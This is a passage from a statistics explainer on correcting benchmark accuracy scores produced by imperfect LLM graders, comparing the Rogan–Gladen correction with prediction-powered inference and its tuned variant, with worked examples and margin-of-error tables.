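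Significance tests on raw scores have the same weakness. Arawjo's simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) showed that these tests produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement between humans and the LLM was "almost perfect".

### Solving for the true accuracy

Rearranging the formula for the observed score p gives

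θ = (p + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM graders. In the example, (0.893 − 0.20)/0.77 is 0.90 and (0.431 − 0.20)/0.77 is 0.30, so the correction recovers both true accuracies.

The formula can also give impossible results. With the same rates, it would correct an observed score of 15% to −6.5%. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the estimate is negative whenever the observed score is below the false-positive rate, 1 − c. A score far below that rate suggests that the grader accepts a smaller share of this model's wrong answers than assumed.

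Researchers have to estimate s and c from labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the grader marks N responses, and annotators label n₁ right answers and n₀ wrong ones from a separate sample. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/N + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/n₀]/(s + c − 1)²

The first term comes from the limited number of responses, and the other two come from the uncertainty in s and c. Dividing by J² enlarges all three. The table gives approximate 95% margins, in percentage points, for 1,000 graded responses.

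| Labels used to estimate s and c | True accuracy 90% | True accuracy 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None needed, rates known exactly | ±2.5 | ±4.0 |
| 180 right and 20 wrong | ±4.5 | ±16.5 |
| 100 right and 100 wrong | ±4.7 | ±8.3 |

The second row shows what 200 random responses from the strong model would provide. Only 20 of those responses would be wrong, so they would measure specificity poorly, and the weak model's score depends mainly on specificity. Its corrected score is 30%, with a range of about 13% to 47%.

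Lee and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the mix of labels to suit the model. They begin with a pilot sample, such as ten right and ten wrong answers, and then aim for the ratio

n₀/n₁ = (1/p − 1)√((1 − c)/(1 − s))

In the example, this gives about three right answers for every wrong one when correcting the strong model's score, and 3.4 wrong answers for every right one when correcting the weak model's. These ratios are difficult to achieve because nobody knows which answers are wrong before labelling them. Labelling more responses from weak models would provide more wrong answers, but these may be easier to detect than a strong model's mistakes.

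In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 200 labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the accuracy where the two kinds of error cancel.

### When error rates differ between models

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the measured s and c apply to the model being scored. If they don't, the correction can make a comparison between models less accurate. In the example with models A and B, suppose researchers measure the rates on A's responses and use them for both models. A's corrected score is 80%, which is right, but B's is (0.845 − 0.20)/0.77, or 83.7%. B's false lead grows from 2.9 points to 3.7 because the correction divides the gap by J.

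*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found larger errors in real data. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology and mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
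| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |

In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma's responses and 0.38 for Qwen's. With shared rates, the wrong model appeared to have a large lead, and the interval excluded zero. Using separate rates removed most of the error, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check was not enough in the mathematics results, where the interval for the difference in J included zero but the correction with shared rates still gave Qwen a clear lead, though the models were almost tied. These graders were much weaker than the best graders of short mathematical answers. In the test of the short-answer grader by Luong and colleagues, J is about 0.98, so dividing by it would hardly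 enlarge an error.

Researchers sometimes have to assume constant error rates because they can label only a small part of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measures an LLM's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review comments, then applies them to 65,704 pairs. Its intervals include the uncertainty in both rates, but not the possibility that the rates differ between groups of pairs. The paper states the constant-rate assumption as a limitation.

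### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. They developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions but few trusted measurements, for example in the study of proteins. A benchmark can apply it as follows:

1. The grader marks all of a model's responses.
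2. Annotators label a random subset of them without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. The researchers calculate the average difference between the human labels and the grader's verdicts in that subset.
4. They add this difference to the grader's score on the remaining responses.

Let g be the grader's verdict and h the human label, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With n labelled responses and N others,

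estimate = (average of g over the N responses) + (average of h − g over the n responses)

variance = Var(g)/N + Var(h − g)/n

Suppose the weak model has 1,200 responses and annotators label 200 of them, accepting 60. The grader accepts 86 of the same 200, made up of 58 right answers and 28 wrong ones. Its acceptance rate on these responses is therefore too high by (86 − 60)/200, or 13 points. If the grader accepts 43.1% of the other 1,000 responses, subtracting 13 points gives an estimated accuracy of 30.1%.

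The confidence interval depends on the variances of h − g and g. The difference h − g is −1 for the 28 false acceptances, +1 for the two false rejections and 0 for the other 170 responses, so its variance is 30/200 − 0.13², or 0.133. The variance of g is 0.431 × 0.569, or 0.245. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.245/1,000 + 0.133/200, or 0.00091, which gives a 95% margin of 5.9 points. The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 30% with a margin of 6.4 points, so in this case the grader makes the estimate only slightly more precise.

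The method works because the labelled responses are a random sample of those being scored, so the average difference between the grader's scores and the human scores on that sample estimates the grader's bias on all the responses. This holds even if the grader makes more mistakes on some kinds of problem than on others. The same formulas apply to partial credit, with marks in place of the 0s and 1s.

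A poor grader can make the original estimate less precise than human labels alone. A tuned version avoids this by giving the grader a weight λ:

estimate = (average of h over the n responses) + λ × (average of g over the N responses − average of g over the n responses)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from human labels alone.

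The next table compares the methods for the same grader, with 200 labels drawn from the scored model's own responses and 1,000 other responses. The figures are approximate 95% margins in percentage points.

| Method | True accuracy 90% | True accuracy 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 | ±6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.5 | ±7.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 | ±5.9 |
| Tuned version | ±3.0 | ±4.8 |

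Here the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. They also show that no standard method can be more precise than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference for right-or-wrong verdicts when the labelled subset is random.

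The difference in interval width is much larger for weak graders. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies, using a random 10% of the choices, about 40 to 50, as human labels. The graders' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned version and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

### How many human labels a grader can save

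The value of a grader depends on ρ, the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the human labels. With an unlimited supply of machine-graded responses, each human label used in the tuned method is worth

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels used alone. For the grader with s = 0.97 and c = 0.80, this is 2.3 for the strong model and 2.0 for the weak one. Even with unlimited responses, the grader would save only about half of the labelling.

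Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two when its agreement with the labels is at least 50% but no higher than the accuracy of the model it grades. The proof covers every unbiased method that uses a random set of labels and treats the problems as a black box. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies, the reduction was usually smaller than that. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

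They note an exception for tasks where judging an answer is much easier than producing it. Comparing a formula with a reference answer is often such a task. The table shows what each label from the short-answer grader of Luong and colleagues (sensitivity 98.5%, specificity 99.6%) would be worth if the grader's error rates stayed the same for stronger models.

| Accuracy of the graded model | Grader's agreement | Value of one label |
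|---|---|---|
| 65.6%, as in the test | 98.9% | 21 |
| 90% | 98.6% | 7.2 |
| 99% | 98.5% | 1.6 |

A reference-based grader can save a great deal of human labelling on a hard benchmark but much less once models solve nearly every problem, even though its agreement with human annotators hardly changes. When a model is 99% accurate, the grader's false rejections outnumber the model's real mistakes, and the grader can reduce the labelling needed by at most a factor of two.

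Arawjo suggests that a grader is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2. At 0.4, each human label provides about as much information as 1.7 labels would without the grader. Arawjo's software needs at least 15 human labels to run the calculation, but a sample that small would usually leave a margin of error far too wide to rank leading models.

### Choosing between the corrections

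| | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Right and wrong answers, possibly from other models | A random sample of the scored model's responses |
| Main assumption | Sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled sample and for the scored model | The labelled responses represent all the responses being scored |
| Adding a new model | Can reuse the old labels if the assumption holds | Needs new labels |
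| Changing the grader | Rerun the grader on the labelled responses | Rerun the grader on the labelled responses |

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays accurate when the labelled sample and the scored responses have different shares of correct answers. Suppose researchers label responses only from the 90% model. For that model, human labels average 0.7 points higher than the grader's, so prediction-powered inference would raise the weak model's score from 43.1% to 43.8%. Rogan–Gladen gives 30%, provided the grader's error rates are the same for both models.

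Fiedler shows that when the tuned version uses labels from another model, its estimate is unbiased only if λ equals 1/J. The weak model's estimate is then 90 + (43.1 − 89.3)/0.77, or 30%, exactly the Rogan–Gladen result. Reusing labels therefore brings back the assumption of equal error rates and the sensitivity to a small J.

When two leading models are a few points apart, labelling a random sample of each model's responses is usually safer, because small differences in error rates could determine which model ranks higher. The estimate can still be wrong when the grader is poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the tuned method identified the better model but put its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the interval excluded the true value. Neither method can correct a mistake that the annotators share with the grader.

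Crayton recommends using matched cases to check the exact comparison a study will report. To compare two models on a benchmark, annotators would label both models' responses to the same random set of problems. Researchers could then estimate the gap between the models' scores directly and resample whole problems to compute its confidence interval. Fiedler adds that researchers should state whether the published scores are raw or corrected, which models supplied the labels, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes.

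Researchers can also concentrate human labelling on the answers that a grader handles badly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for choosing how many human and LLM ratings to collect to detect a given effect, and assigns more human ratings to categories where the LLM predicts human ratings poorly. For a physics benchmark, researchers might label a larger share of the answers that depend on units or conventions than of the simple polynomials, then reweight the results to account for the uneven sampling.
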